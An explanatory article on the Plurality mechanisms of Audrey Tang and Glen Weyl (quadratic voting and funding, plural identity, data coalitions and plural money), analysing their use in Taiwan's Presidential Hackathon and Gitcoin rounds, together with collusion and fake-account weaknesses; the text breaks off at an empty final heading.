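# Audrey Tang's Plurality mechanisms: quadratic voting and funding, plural identity, data coalitions and plural money

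## What Audrey Tang proposes and where the ideas came from

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first Minister of Digital Affairs, and the American economist E. Glen Weyl use "Plurality" to mean technology that helps people cooperate across social differences. It is also the title of the book they published in 2024 with more than a hundred volunteers. The book covers topics from virtual reality to land tax, and five of its proposals concern how a group makes decisions and shares resources: quadratic voting, quadratic funding, plural identity, data coalitions and plural money. Taiwan's government used some of these while Tang was in office. Tang has argued for the others but has not put them into practice there.

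### Tang's public work

Tang was a free-software programmer before entering government, and became known in Taiwan through g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of volunteer programmers and activists that began in 2012. Its founders, among them Kao Chia-liang, thought the government's websites were poor. They copied the public data, built better pages and put them at addresses ending in g0v.tw instead of gov.tw. Some ministers later adopted the improved versions for official services, according to "The Life of a Digital Democracy", a chapter of the book *Plurality*. In 2014 protesters occupied Taiwan's legislature for 24 days over a trade agreement with China, and Tang left a job at a Californian software company to help them broadcast their message, according to a 2024 profile in TIME.

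After the protests, the government tried to win over the young activists. It made Tang minister without portfolio in 2016, responsible for open government, social innovation and youth participation. In August 2022 it created a Ministry of Digital Affairs and put Tang in charge. Tang left that post in 2024 and became Taiwan's Cyber Ambassador. Tang still held that title in 2026, according to Columbia SIPA's profile *Audrey Tang* and GovInsider's *Taiwan's first digital minister on building a trustworthy public system in the digital era*, which covers a talk Tang gave in Madrid that May. The digital minister in September 2026 was Lin Yi-jing, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan digital minister discusses AI, cybersecurity during U.S. visit* (2026).

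### Weyl's voting rule reaches Taiwan

The formulas came from economics, not from Tang. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) responds to a familiar complaint about majority rule. One person, one vote gives everybody an equal chance to affect the result but no extra weight to people with much more at stake, so a lukewarm majority can override a minority that cares intensely. The paper proposes quadratic voting, under which each further vote for the same option costs more than the one before. Eric Posner, a law professor, and Weyl then included the rule in *Radical Markets* (2018), a book of five proposals for redesigning markets and politics. Another was a tax under which owners name the price of their own property, pay tax on that price, and must sell to anyone who offers it. Both proposals use prices to get people to reveal what they privately want.

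Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced Weyl to Tang in 2018. Weyl and Buterin also launched the RadicalxChange Foundation, a non-profit that promotes the book's ideas, and Tang joined its board. Tang and Peng (2019), in *"Quadratic Voting" and "Common Ownership Self-Assessed Tax"*, a column from Taiwan's government innovation lab, write that the board seat is unpaid. They add that Taiwan barred civil servants from holding posts in foreign non-profits until October 2018, a rule they had pushed to change. They also announce that the Presidential Hackathon, the government's yearly competition for public-service projects, had adopted quadratic voting.

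Tang brought a voting rule into government while serving on the board of RadicalxChange, the foundation that promoted it. Tang's website listed the board seat as current in 2026. Tang took no pay and disclosed both roles together, so the overlap was not concealed. The overlap still matters for the evidence, because many accounts of how well the tools worked in Taiwan come from Tang, Weyl or RadicalxChange, and all three have a stake in whether the tools succeeded.

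### From "quadratic" to "plural"

The 2019 column explains quadratic voting in the terms of *Radical Markets*, as a well-designed mechanism that gets individuals to disclose their private opinions honestly. The explanation does not mention groups. In April 2022, the RadicalxChange foundation announced in *A New Chapter for RadicalxChange* that its early premises had often been "too individualistic", and it renamed its tools. Quadratic voting became plural voting, quadratic funding became plural funding, and the foundation's identity and property schemes got similar new names.

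The change of mind also had a technical reason. The formulas give good results if each participant acts alone, but colleagues, members of one ethnic group or users of one blockchain already coordinate to some degree. Buterin (2024) explains in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* that quadratic funding, which he invented with Weyl and the economist Zoë Hitzig, is provably ideal when donors are independent, but that two donors who collude can extract unlimited money from it. People in a small community know each other and can spot this. RadicalxChange's answer for larger communities was to record group membership in non-transferable digital tokens and give less matching money to donors who hold the same token.

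The philosophy came partly from Tang. In *Why I Am a Pluralist*, Weyl (2022) credits three fellow board members, Tang, the political philosopher Danielle Allen and the artist Christopher Kulendran Thomas, with much of what he had learned since *Radical Markets*. The essay treats groups as important in themselves, and rejects both the picture of society as isolated individuals and the picture of it as a single whole, such as the nation. In a conversation archived on SayIt (2025), Tang similarly describes individuals as the points where their relationships intersect. Tang also used the word "plurality" before Weyl did. Plurality's *What is ⿻?* (the symbol is the book's sign for Plurality) traces the word's use as the name of a technological agenda to Tang in 2016, and notes that the Mandarin word in Tang's ministerial title, *shuwei*, means both "digital" and "plural".

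The new names do not always mean a new mechanism. For voting, RadicalxChange argued in the 2022 announcement that "plural" better conveys how the rule helps groups find common ground. It also expected the group tokens to transform voting, but it set out no new calculation for this. For funding, it did propose a different calculation that uses the tokens. But *Plural Funding*, RadicalxChange's guide for newcomers, gives the original square-root formula under the new name. Readers therefore have to check whether an organisation that used "plural" voting or funding took social ties into account.

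### The book

*Plurality* came out on 20 May 2024, according to RadicalxChange's launch notice, *⿻ 數位 Plurality* (2024). The book began as a blog post by Weyl. TIME's profile names Weyl as the primary author and says that Tang contributed ideas and built the website, while other volunteers edited, drew graphics or wrote whole chapters. The contributors worked in public on GitHub, a site for shared software projects, and gave up copyright in the result. Buterin reports that they used a version of quadratic funding without money to help record who had contributed what. Quadratic funding with money had raised only $332.84 for the book from 87 people by February 2024, according to Plurality's *Social Markets*. This was on Gitcoin, a platform that matches donations to open-source software.

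Tang and co-authors say they want a third course between two futures they dislike, one in which a small elite governs through artificial intelligence and one in which markets and blockchains dissolve common institutions. They offer Taiwan as the main proof that such a course exists. Sara Newland, a political scientist at Smith College, cautioned in TIME that digital democracy may have helped make Taiwan well governed, but good government may equally have made the digital experiments possible.

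The book's ideas did not all come from Tang. Weyl and Tang both say that its grand ambitions are Weyl's, including the 2030 targets of a million copies and a billion sympathisers. Tang told a friend that the reason for spending so much time on the book was to make Weyl "feel better and sleep better". Buterin, who contributed to the text, attributes much of its work on discounting agreement among connected people to another contributor, Puja Ohlhaver, whose interests differ somewhat from Weyl's and Tang's. Tang's own statements tend to be broader, without committing to a particular formula. Tang defines plurality as "community by design" and compares social conflict to geothermal energy, something to tap rather than flee. In Madrid, Tang complained that elections collect the public's views only in short bursts, years apart.

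### The five tools

Each tool answers a practical problem.

- Quadratic voting gives every voter a fixed budget of credits to spread over many options, at a rising price per vote, so that a group choosing between projects learns how much people want each one as well as how many want it.
- Quadratic funding adds money from a common pot to people's donations and favours projects with many separate donors, because markets pay too little for goods, such as free software, that anyone can use without paying.
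- Plural identity lets people prove who they are through the friends, schools, doctors and public offices that already know them, so that an online vote or fund can check who takes part without one central register or a body scan.
- A data coalition negotiates for its members over the use of data about them, since one person's data gives that person almost no bargaining power.
- Plural money is a currency that a community issues and governs itself, with limits or taxes on exchange into ordinary money, so that value people create in the community stays there.

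The two quadratic rules and the idea of a union for data date from the *Radical Markets* period. Community currencies, or plural money, are the newest part of the programme, and Buterin lists them as an addition. They are designed to make it harder to take value out of a community than it is with ordinary money, which runs against the earlier book's enthusiasm for markets.

### The idea behind them

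Tang and Weyl base their tools on the view that influence should grow with how many people support something and how strongly. They also hold that agreement among people with no ties to each other should count for more than the same amount of agreement within one group.

Plurality's *⿻ Voting* takes the statistical argument for the last part from Lionel Penrose, who worked on the weighting of votes in the 1940s. Suppose 10,000 people vote yes or no independently, each as if tossing a coin. Most of the votes cancel out, and the typical gap between the two sides is about the square root of 10,000, or 100 votes. A bloc of 100 people who always vote together shifts the result by 100 every time, so it has about as much influence as the 10,000 independent voters. Doubling one holder's votes therefore more than doubles the holder's power. To correct for this, Penrose proposed letting voting weight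 grow only with the square root of a party's stake. Quadratic voting applies the same correction to a single voter, so four times the credits buy twice the votes.

The plural versions extend the correction from one person to people who resemble each other. Weyl's 2022 essay states the principle that a proposal supported across several social groups deserves more credence than one with the same individual support from a single group. Buterin gives an example of how a vote along these lines could work. Every pair of voters receives one vote, which is divided among the issues on which the two agree. Suppose three friends who agree on almost everything vote yes on a question, and two people who agree on nothing else vote no. The two no voters put their whole shared vote into this question. The three friends form three pairs, but each pair has spread its vote over many issues, so together they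 contribute only 11/12 of a vote and the no side wins.

Many readers will think that result plainly unfair, since the three lose partly because they agree about other matters. The voting chapter argues that ordinary majority rule lets the same groups win repeatedly, which hardens existing divisions, whereas discounting the votes of habitual allies forces people to look for new partners. That argument is serious where a society has a permanent minority, but weaker where people agree because they share a real interest. A mining town whose residents all want the same hospital would have its votes discounted along with those of a crowd of fake accounts, because the formula treats both groups the same way. Buterin also warns that if a system infers people's ties from what they post online, people will start posting so as to look unconnected.

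The voting chapter acknowledges that any such discount needs an identity system that can record social ties. Plural identity therefore belongs in the same programme as voting and funding, which in their plain quadratic form don't account for who knows whom. Data coalitions and plural money fit the principle more loosely. They share the concern for groups but do not weigh one person's support against another's. Buterin, a sympathetic reader, remarks that the "Plurality vibe" sometimes groups together quite separate ideas, and that a person can accept one and reject another.

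### What Tang used in office

Quadratic voting has the clearest record, since Tang announced its adoption in the Presidential Hackathon while a minister. The evidence for two more tools comes from the jointly written chapter on Taiwan. It describes a government-supported programme of data coalitions, in which hackathon teams pooled data for purposes such as monitoring air quality and used it to bargain for cooperation from agencies and companies. It also reports that the government later awarded projects money rather than only trophies, using an extension of quadratic voting to funding. These projects included work on food-safety inspections.

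Plural identity and plural money do not appear in that account. The chapter lists ten more Taiwanese programmes, from residence permits for open-source contributors to fast broadband, but none is a plural identity system or a community currency. Tang supports both ideas through the book and the foundation. When RadicalxChange presented plural money in 2022, it was still asking volunteers to work out the details, beginning with the tax on transfers.

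## Running a quadratic vote: the rule and Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon

Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon has used quadratic voting for its public ballot since 2019. For several of those years, the organisers have published the number of voters and votes for each proposal, so outsiders can check how people used the rule and how much their votes affected the result.

### Why the price is a square

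In a quadratic vote, v votes for one option cost v² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so the second vote adds 3 credits, the third adds 5 and the ninth adds 17. The last of v votes costs 2v − 1 credits, or roughly 2v, so the price of one more vote rises in line with the number already bought.

Suppose a voter would gain u if a proposal succeeded and thinks that one more vote has a chance p of tipping the result, so that vote is worth pu to the voter. If a credit spent elsewhere on the ballot is worth c, the voter stops buying at v votes, where pu = 2cv, so v = pu/(2c). As long as p is the same for every proposal, votes rise in proportion to u, so someone who cares three times as much about one proposal as about another gives it three times as many votes.

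Other pricing rules don't produce this result. At a flat price per vote, a voter does best by spending the whole budget on their favourite. If v votes cost v³, a voter who cared four times as much would buy only twice as many votes, so the tally would understate strong preferences.

Because the credits are free, votes show how much a person cares about each proposal relative to the others, but not whether that person cares more than the next voter. With 99 credits, a voter who cares three times as much about one proposal as about each of two others can cast 9, 3 and 3 votes, which use 81, 9 and 9 credits. Someone with ten times as much at stake in all three would cast the same ballot. Paying in real money would put voters' preferences on a common scale, but it would also give rich voters more votes.

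Plurality illustrates the rule with the strategy game *Civilization VI*, in which players spend points on extra votes in a world congress, and each extra vote takes more points than the last. Players can save points for a later session or spend them on something else, so they have a reason to use fewer on decisions that matter little to them. Hackathon voters don't have that reason, because they can't use leftover credits after the ballot closes.

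The derivation also requires each voter to see the same chance of changing the result on every proposal. A voter who thinks the favourite is certain to get through should move credits to a borderline proposal, and the votes then reflect guesses about how others will vote as well as preferences. Voters must also act independently, which Penrose's square-root argument requires too.

### How the hackathon works

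Under its 2026 rules, the Presidential Hackathon has two stages (總統盃黑客松, 2026). Civil servants and members of the public form teams of up to ten and propose ways to improve public services with data. The 2026 contest took proposals until 31 August and held its public ballot from 1 to 10 September. Judges then cut the field to 20 teams, which got about eight weeks of expert coaching. The judges met on 11 November to choose five winners. Each winning team receives NT$200,000 and a trophy from the president at a ceremony set for 13 December.

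The voters' handbook, 總統盃黑客松's *民眾票選操作說明手冊* (2026), explains how to vote. A voter registers on Join, the government's platform for public participation, then confirms an email address by clicking a link and a phone number by entering a code from a text message. Someone with two phone numbers could presumably register twice. The voter gets 99 credits, chooses how many votes to give each proposal and saves the ballot. Voters may leave credits unspent and can change their votes until the deadline. Only the last saved version counts.

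With 99 credits, a voter can cast nine votes for one proposal, which takes 81 credits and leaves 18, one short of the 19 needed for a tenth vote. Even a voter who supports only one proposal therefore has credits left that can only go to others. Spreading credits gives many more votes: four votes for each of six proposals take 96 credits and make 24 votes. In *民眾平方投票說明* (2021), a guide for voters that also appeared on the Coast Guard's website, the organisers argued that the system encourages people to learn about more proposals. The same guide gave the rule backwards, as 2 credits for 4 votes and 3 credits for 9. Under that rule, each extra vote would take fewer credits, and voters would get the most votes by putting all their credits on one proposal.

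Judges mostly decide who wins. In 2026 the ballot counted for 12% of the first-stage score, because it supplied 30% of the mark for "social impact", which made up 40% of that score. Judges could add bonuses of up to 10%. The criteria for choosing the five winners list feasibility, social impact, innovation and progress since the first stage, but not the ballot.

The ballot counted for even less under the hackathon's 2021 rules. It made up 30% of a criterion worth 30% of the first-stage score, or 9% of that score. Judges could also give a 10% bonus to any proposal that answered a wish posted by a citizen, which could outweigh the entire public vote. Only the judges scored the two later rounds. Tang, who was also on RadicalxChange's board at the time, chaired the panel. Neither set of rules includes a method for converting a proposal's vote total into a score.

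In 2023 the digital ministry also planned to use the rule to help choose judges for the hackathon's separate international contest. Under the plan in 數位發展部's *總統盃黑客松國際松* (2023), verified members of the public from any country would spend 99 credits on a list of candidates, and the ministry would invite candidates in order of support.

### What the tallies show

The table uses the organisers' tallies for 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The average number of proposals each person backed is the total number of voters across all proposals, counting a person once for each proposal they backed, divided by the number of people who took part in the ballot.

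| Year | People | Proposals backed per person | Proposal with most votes | Its fate | Winner with fewest voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,536 | 2.7 | No. 67: 970 voters, 4,269 votes | Did not win | No. 39: 72 voters |
| 2022 | 5,400 | 2.3 | No. 184: 419 voters, 3,389 votes | Missed the shortlist of 20 | No. 50: 44 voters |
| 2023 | 6,824 | 2.7 | No. 4: 627 voters, 3,467 votes | Shortlisted, did not win | No. 124: 43 voters |
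| 2024 | 7,267 | 1.8 | No. 65: 1,742 voters, 15,082 votes | Shortlisted, missed the final ten | No. 122: 38 voters |

For 2020 the organisers reported that 10,713 people took part and 9,536 of them voted. The later figures are for people who "took part", so they may include some who logged in but didn't vote, and the true averages for those years may be slightly higher.

Most voters evidently came to support one proposal or a few, although each ballot offered more than 150. That is a weak result for a system meant to encourage voters to explore.

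The 2024 leader, a proposal about trusts for older people, shows this most clearly. Its 1,742 supporters gave it an average of 8.7 votes each, out of a possible nine. If all of them had given nine, it would have received 15,678 votes, 596 more than it did. So at most 596 supporters gave fewer than nine, and at least 1,146 gave the maximum. When that many people give the maximum, the ballot can no longer separate strong support from very strong support, and the total mainly reflects the number of supporters.

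Counting each proposal's voters instead of its votes would have produced much the same leaders. The five proposals with the most votes in 2024 were also the five with the most voters. The same is true of the top four in 2023 and the top three in 2022.

Votes and judges' choices did overlap. Of the 20 proposals with the most votes each year, the judges shortlisted ten in 2022, seven in 2023 and twelve in 2024. Chance alone would give two or three. The overlap may be partly because votes counted toward the score, but judges and voters may also have liked the same proposals for the same reasons.

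The exceptions show that a big vote did not guarantee selection. In 2023 the proposals that came second and third, a neighbourhood machine for recycling cards and a plan for hydrogen energy, missed the shortlist, while a proposal with 38 voters to improve the Join platform itself got in. In 2024 all five leaders reached the shortlist, but three of them, including the one far ahead in the vote, missed the final ten. The other two were among the five winners, along with no. 122, a platform for coordinating long-term care. No. 122 had 38 voters, fewer than the 60 for an entry that still had a placeholder title.

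The public's first choice lost in all four years, but that doesn't mean the judges were wrong. A few thousand people who choose to vote online are a poor sample of a country of 23 million, and teams with large organisations behind them can bring in more voters, so giving the ballot a small share of the score is a reasonable precaution. But it also means we can't tell from the hackathon whether quadratic voting picks good projects, because the judges picked the winners.

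### Strategic voting and slates

Describing the rule's use in the hackathon and in Colorado's legislature, Tang said that it helps "make sure that there's no strategic voting" and gives people an incentive to reveal their true preferences. The derivation supports this claim for people who vote alone and see the same chance of success for every option, but not for people who can make deals.

If five teams have 170 supporters each, and every supporter gives nine votes to their own team, each team gets 1,530 votes. If the teams instead agree to share support, all 850 people spread their credits over the five proposals. With 98 credits, a person can give three proposals four votes each and two proposals five each, an average of 4.4. Each team then gets about 3,740 votes, more than double, although nobody has changed their mind about which proposal is best. If every vote took one credit, the teams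 would gain nothing by sharing, since each would receive a fifth of the credits from five times as many people. The gain comes entirely from the quadratic rule, under which the first few votes for any proposal use few credits.

The 2020 tally contains a very similar pattern. Five proposals about the sea and fishing (nos. 65 to 68 and no. 82) each drew between 818 and 970 voters, who gave them between 3.8 and 4.4 votes on average. We would expect these numbers if roughly the same people spread their credits over all five, which is known as slate voting. General enthusiasm for the sea does not explain the pattern well, because other marine proposals drew far fewer voters. A distress device for fishing boats had 97, and a plan to turn fishing boats into floating weather stations had 74.

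A second cluster consists of six proposals, mostly about electricity: nos. 147, 148, 149, 160, 163 and 188. Each had between 563 and 759 voters, who gave it an average of 3.1 to 4.4 votes. Casting four votes for each of six proposals uses 96 of a voter's 99 credits.

This is an inference from vote totals. The organisers do not publish individual ballots, so outsiders cannot confirm that the same people voted for all five marine proposals, or that anyone asked them to.

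A defender of the rule can also reply that it is meant to spread votes. People who work at sea may sincerely want all five proposals, and the ballot lets them support all five. The totals don't show whether votes were spread because of a shared interest or a bargain between teams. A bargain would also be hard to enforce, since a supporter could promise to share votes and then quietly give nine to one team.

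The rule did hold the marine group back a little. Its five proposals had the most voters, but they took only four of the first five places because a proposal on the supply of face masks, twelfth by number of voters, came third by number of votes. It had only 452 voters, but they gave it eight votes each. Posner and Weyl designed quadratic voting to let a smaller group with strong feelings overtake a larger one with milder feelings, as happened here.

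The judges chose none of the marine proposals and one from the electricity group, no. 188, which uses data from smart meters to advise households on saving power. If there was a slate, it therefore had little influence on the final result, though a slate would be a greater risk in a contest that gave the ballot more weight.

Colorado is a harder test, because legislators belong to parties and routinely bargain with one another. Plurality reports that the state legislature often uses quadratic voting to set spending priorities, which shows that working politicians find the rule usable. Neither Tang's remark nor the book's passing mention offers evidence on whether the rule changed what legislators funded or stopped them from trading votes.

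### What became of the winners

When quadratic voting was new to the hackathon, Tang said that the government had delivered "five out of five" of the previous year's winning projects. The organisers' later counts are more mixed. At a 2023 briefing for applicants, they said that ten of the first 25 winners were online and in use.

總統盃黑客松's *宣傳徵件及應用講座說明會(國內松)* (2026), another briefing for applicants, has a longer list that covers all 41 winners from 2018 to 2025. It places 24 projects at "operational validation" (the most advanced of its three labels), eight at "service validation" and nine at "proof of concept". Six of those nine won in 2025, the latest year covered.

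Projects with the top label vary widely in their success. One led to a health ministry system that more than 99% of home-nursing agencies use. Another is a demonstration web page on water quality in the Tamsui River, which its makers keep up to date. A 2024 winner that planned to carry medicine by drone led the health ministry to start a drone service, which has flown medicine to a disaster-hit township in Hualien. These accounts come from the organisers, who have an interest in reporting success.

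Even taken at face value, the figures provide little evidence about the voting rule's effect. Four of the five winners from 2018, before the hackathon used quadratic voting, now have the top label. So do 15 of the 20 winners from 2019 to 2022, nearly the same proportion.

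## Distributing money: quadratic funding and plural money

In quadratic funding, people give their own money, and a sponsor adds to it from a matching pool, whereas hackathon voters spend free credits.

### Why shared goods go short of money

Suppose 100 people use a free program, and each would gain 5 cents of benefit from another dollar spent improving it. That dollar would produce $5 of benefit, but nobody has a selfish reason to give it, because the giver would get only 5 cents of that benefit. Plurality explains in its chapter on markets that they undersupply goods that serve many people at little extra cost and are hard to restrict to those who pay. Charging for access brings in money but shuts out people who would have cost almost nothing to serve.

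Governments and charities can pay instead, though their officials often know less than users about which projects deserve support. A sponsor can draw on what users know by matching their donations. But under simple matching, a company or a rich donor can steer most of the matching pool by giving a lot.

### The formula

Under quadratic funding, the sponsor takes the square root of each donation to a project, adds up the roots and squares the sum. If the donations are c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives

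F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The donors' money makes up part of F and the matching pool pays the rest. If 100 people give $1 each, the roots add up to 100 and the project receives $10,000, of which $9,900 is matching money. If one person gives $100, the root is 10 and the project receives $100, with no matching money.

Squaring the sum of the roots makes up for the selfish donor's missing incentive. If that sum is S, a small extra donation from donor i, who has given cᵢ, raises the project's total by S/√cᵢ dollars per dollar given. The donor keeps giving until that increase is worth only a dollar to them. At that point, one more dollar in the project's budget is worth √cᵢ/S dollars to donor i. These amounts add up to $1 across all donors, so giving stops where another dollar of funding would be worth one dollar to the whole group. In the example, each of the 100 donors stops when an extra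 dollar of funding is worth 1 cent to them.

This is the basis for the claim that the rule is efficient. The claim assumes that donors decide independently and that raising the matching money does no damage elsewhere.

### When the pool is too small

Real sponsors have a fixed sum to spend. Suppose 100 people give $1 each to project A, 25 people give $4 each to project B, and the sponsor has $5,000 for matching. Each project has raised $100, and the formula gives matches of $9,900 for A and $2,400 for B, or $12,300 in all. The sponsor therefore multiplies each match by 5,000/12,300 and pays $4,024 to A and $976 to B.

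Scaling keeps the matches in proportion but breaks the efficiency result. When A's claim on the pool grows, the fraction paid on every claim falls, so a small extra donation from one of A's donors raises A's budget by only about $9 for each dollar given, instead of $100. Donors therefore stop giving while another dollar of funding would still be worth about $11 to them as a group. Projects also start to compete for matching money. If one more person gives $1 to A, about $16 of it moves from B to A. With a fixed pool, the formula divides a grant budget according to public support but no longer determines how large the budget should be.

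Gitcoin, which has used the formula most, distributes money from fixed pools. Gitcoin's *Radical Results* describes an early round in which 132 people gave $13,242 to software projects on the Ethereum blockchain and the pool added $25,000. Gitcoin's *GG22 Results & Recap* reports that in late 2024 more than 28,000 donors gave $294,972 and the pool held $1.5 million, about $5 for each dollar donated.

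### False accounts and real friends

The donor who gave $100 and got no match can open 100 accounts, send $1 from each and collect $9,900 in matching funds. Splitting the same $100 across 1,000 accounts, at 10 cents each, raises the match to $99,900. If the donor also runs the project, the match is profit.

One hundred friends can get the same $9,900 without false accounts if each gives $1 to a project that one of them owns. Identity checks stop one person from posing as many, but they don't prevent this kind of collusion. Even two people can double their money. If each gives $1 million to a project they own together, the formula awards it $4 million, and the same works with any larger sum. A fixed matching pool limits the loss, but the money then comes out of other projects' funding.

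Tang has acknowledged the problem for voting as well. In mid-2023, Tang met the non-profit that supports Ethereum, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Ethereum Foundation* contains the transcript. While discussing bribery, Tang agreed that quadratic voting "encourages collusion, actually", which is hard to reconcile with Tang's earlier remark that the rule prevents strategic voting. Barry Whitehat, a cryptographer at the meeting, described a ballot on which voters can secretly replace the digital key that authorises their vote. Bribers have little reason to pay because they can't tell whether the vote they bought was valid. Friends who want to help each other can still collude, however, because they don't need proof of how the others voted.

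### Discounting connected donors

Other remedies change the formula. When the square is expanded, the match is a sum of 2√(cᵢcⱼ) over all pairs of donors. In the example, each of the 4,950 pairs adds $2, for a total of $9,900. Buterin proposed giving each pair a fixed budget of matching money, divided among the projects that both donors support.

Suppose that budget is 50 cents. The two millionaires now get 50 cents between them, and an attacker with 100 accounts gets at most $2,475, however much the accounts donate. But an attacker with 200 accounts has 19,900 pairs and can collect $9,950. Buterin concedes that the possible loss grows with the square of the number of accounts, and calls finding a better rule an open research problem. The limit also applies to honest people, so 100 strangers with nothing in common except this project can't bring in more than $2,475.

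Weyl, Joel Miller and Leon Erichsen proposed a different discount, called cluster matching, which sorts donors into groups. In its simplest form, the sponsor adds up the donations within each group before taking the square root. If all 100 donors belong to one group, their $100 counts as one donation and gets no match. If they form ten groups of ten, the project receives $1,000, including a $900 match. The project gets the full $9,900 match only if no two donors share a group.

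The sponsor then has to know which donors belong to the same groups. It can ask for membership records, which exposes people's affiliations, or guess from their donations. Gitcoin guessed from donations, and some of the donors it discounted were evidently real supporters.

### Gitcoin's record

Gitcoin began matching donations in 2019. It distributed $700,000 that year and $21.4 million in 2022, according to Blocktrend, a Taiwanese blockchain news outlet that has received Gitcoin grants. By the end of 2022 it had funded 3,745 projects. Plurality puts the total for Gitcoin and similar platforms at over $100 million. Later rounds were modest by comparison. The autumn 2023 round had $1.2 million to distribute, and four rounds of that size in a year would have paid out less than a quarter of Gitcoin's 2022 total.

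That 2023 round used cluster matching. A project called EtherScore had offered its donors a digital badge, and more than 3,700 people donated. Gitcoin's identity check removed about 800 of them. The matching rule then discounted about 2,300 more, apparently because they had come only for the badge. That left 643 donors, and EtherScore still finished first.

Blocktrend went from 127 supporters to 103 and lost about $2,400. It believes the missing 24 were loyal readers who had joined Gitcoin just to support it. Nawonmesh, a project in poor villages in India, lost 87% of its match. Its organisers replied that people living on less than $2 a day would not give to unrelated projects just to look independent. Under the rule, giving to only one project counted as a sign of coordination. It often is, but newcomers give in the same way.

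These figures count the donors that the software discounted. Nobody has established how many of those donors were fake, so the figures don't measure how much fraud there was.

Organisers of later rounds disagreed about whether to use the discount. HazelHu (2024) reports in *GG21 Asia Round Retrospective* that a 2024 round for Asian projects used only cluster matching to divide 75,000 DAI, a digital currency that tracks the dollar, among 89 projects. The organisers of an environmental round later that year left out a version of cluster matching because they felt it "skewed results too unfavorably" against newcomers, according to Gitcoin's *GG22 Ma Earth Grants Round Retrospective*. That round had 931 donors and a $200,000 pool.

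The donation platform Giveth ran two rounds for Gitcoin in October 2025 with several defences. Donors had to pass an identity check, donations of $1 or less got no match, and in the round for developer tools no project could take more than $10,000 of the $200,000 pool. Giveth's staff still found fake donors who had passed the check. Removing them made no practical difference to the results once the discount for connected donors was in place. This is encouraging evidence for the discount, but it comes from the organiser and covers only the fakes that staff found.

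### Quadratic funding in Taiwan

At the 2023 meeting, Tang said the government and the Ethereum community had already run a quadratic funding round with participants in the Presidential Hackathon. Tang said the round had helped legitimise the method, but did not give its date, the size of the funding pool, the number of donors or the results.

Tang described a much larger scheme, the "Call for 100 Proposals", as building on that experiment. The Ministry of Digital Affairs wanted projects that used communications technology for social purposes, such as helping blind people get around. It received 970 entries in two months, and 30 experts cut them to 100 before the public gave any money, according to its *「公益創新・徵案100」徵案結果報告* (2023). Fifty teams then raised money through three Taiwanese crowdfunding sites, WaBay, flyingV and zeczec, which the ministry's Administration for Digital Industries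 had recruited.

The sites took in about NT$9.5 million from more than 7,700 contributions, an average of roughly NT$1,200, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *公益創新．徵案100* (2024). Companies and foundations gave over NT$12 million more. The ministry used the quadratic funding results for half of each team's score and chose 20 teams. Each received NT$1 million at once and could earn NT$1 million, NT$2 million or NT$4 million more by meeting later targets.

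The ministry called this quadratic funding, but it had no matching pool that paid out according to the formula. Donations helped decide which teams won fixed prizes. An extra donor could be worth at least NT$1 million to a team by lifting it from 21st place to 20th, or could change nothing, so the efficiency argument doesn't apply. Tang said the arrangement with the crowdfunding sites would eventually "morph into plural funding", which suggests that the ministry had not yet discounted donations from connected donors.

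FAB DAO, a private Taiwanese association of artists and volunteers that runs on blockchain software, held a funding round with a matching pool in November 2023. *FAB DAO Grant is Great*, the group's report by mashbean and a colleague, records 32 donors who gave a total of $93.57, with about $1,370 of matching money for 13 teams. The teams received between $35 and $191 each, and 12 of the 13 belonged to members or their acquaintances. The organisers saw no sign of false accounts, and suggested that the pool may have been too small to tempt anyone. The platform's match figures differed from their own, so they recalculated everything by hand. Mashbean worked in Tang's ministry that year, though the round was not a government project.

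### Money that stays in a community

Quadratic funding pays projects in ordinary money, which recipients can spend anywhere. The designers of plural money consider this a weakness. In *Plural Money* (2022), Matt Prewitt of RadicalxChange argues that members build up a community's wealth together, but that ordinary money lets any one of them sell their share and take the proceeds away. If that is easy, people have less reason to help each other in the hope of a later return. Prewitt accepts that people must be free to leave a community, but thinks they have a much weaker claim to take their capital with them.

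Many kinds of institution could issue such a currency. Prewitt and Weyl (2022), in *Plural Money, Socially-Provided Goods, and the Principal-Agent Problem*, suggest that cities are well placed to begin, and that companies could pay staff expenses in money that works only at approved sellers. Their first example is a housing voucher. If everyone gets a voucher for a basic flat, some people have no use for theirs, but letting them sell it would favour the rich. So they propose a lottery in which a holder gives up one voucher for at most a 25% chance of winning four. They would also let people save vouchers with interest, or perhaps spend them on health or education. The book's own examples, which Buterin quotes, include university meal credit. Two universities might accept each other's credit, but students could not sell it for cash without the community's consent.

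In Prewitt's design, the community also owns assets, such as a car or an office building, and members bid in its currency for the right to use them for a fixed period. They pay a fee to the community treasury, much like the property tax in *Radical Markets*. Members vote on how much currency to issue, what to do with the treasury and whether to sell an asset permanently.

A tax discourages members from sending the currency outside their community. Suppose a member whose currency and licences are worth 100 units wants to send 2 units to an outsider. The member pays 2 times the square root of 100, or 20 units, of which 2 go to the outsider and 18 to the treasury. A member with 10,000 units would pay 200 to send the same 2. Transfers to a community with many of the same members are taxed at a lower rate, and the system blocks transfers to anyone whose identity no participating community has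 verified.

Friends can collude to get around the square root, as they can in quadratic funding. A member who moves 10,000 units out in one transfer delivers only 100 to the recipient, but 100 members who move out 100 units each deliver 10 apiece, or 1,000 in total. A rich member could spread the money among friends first, because Prewitt would let members who belong to exactly the same communities pay each other tax-free.

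### Objections and replies

A currency that is hard to exchange is less useful, so people may refuse it. Prewitt and Weyl reply that earlier community currencies failed because they were too easy to exchange, so holders kept thinking in dollars and cashed out. Some friction is therefore necessary, though experiments would have to determine how much.

The restrictions could also trap people. Under Prewitt's tax, someone who has saved 100 units and must move away can take out only 10 in a single transfer. The distinction between leaving and removing capital is little help to someone whose savings are all in the currency. RadicalxChange's *Plural Money*, a guide for possible users, concedes that members may feel "trapped" if the tax is too steep, and lets each community set its own rate.

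Plural money would also take work to run. Prewitt exempts payments for personal services, such as haircuts, because the buyer can't resell them outside the community. But a member could pay another to build furniture and then sell it outside for dollars. Prewitt admits the loophole and expects communities to need something like case law, and probably rewards for informers. He argues that communities solve harder problems all the time. That may be true, but they usually have a stronger reason to solve those problems than to police payments between members.

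### Two month-long trials

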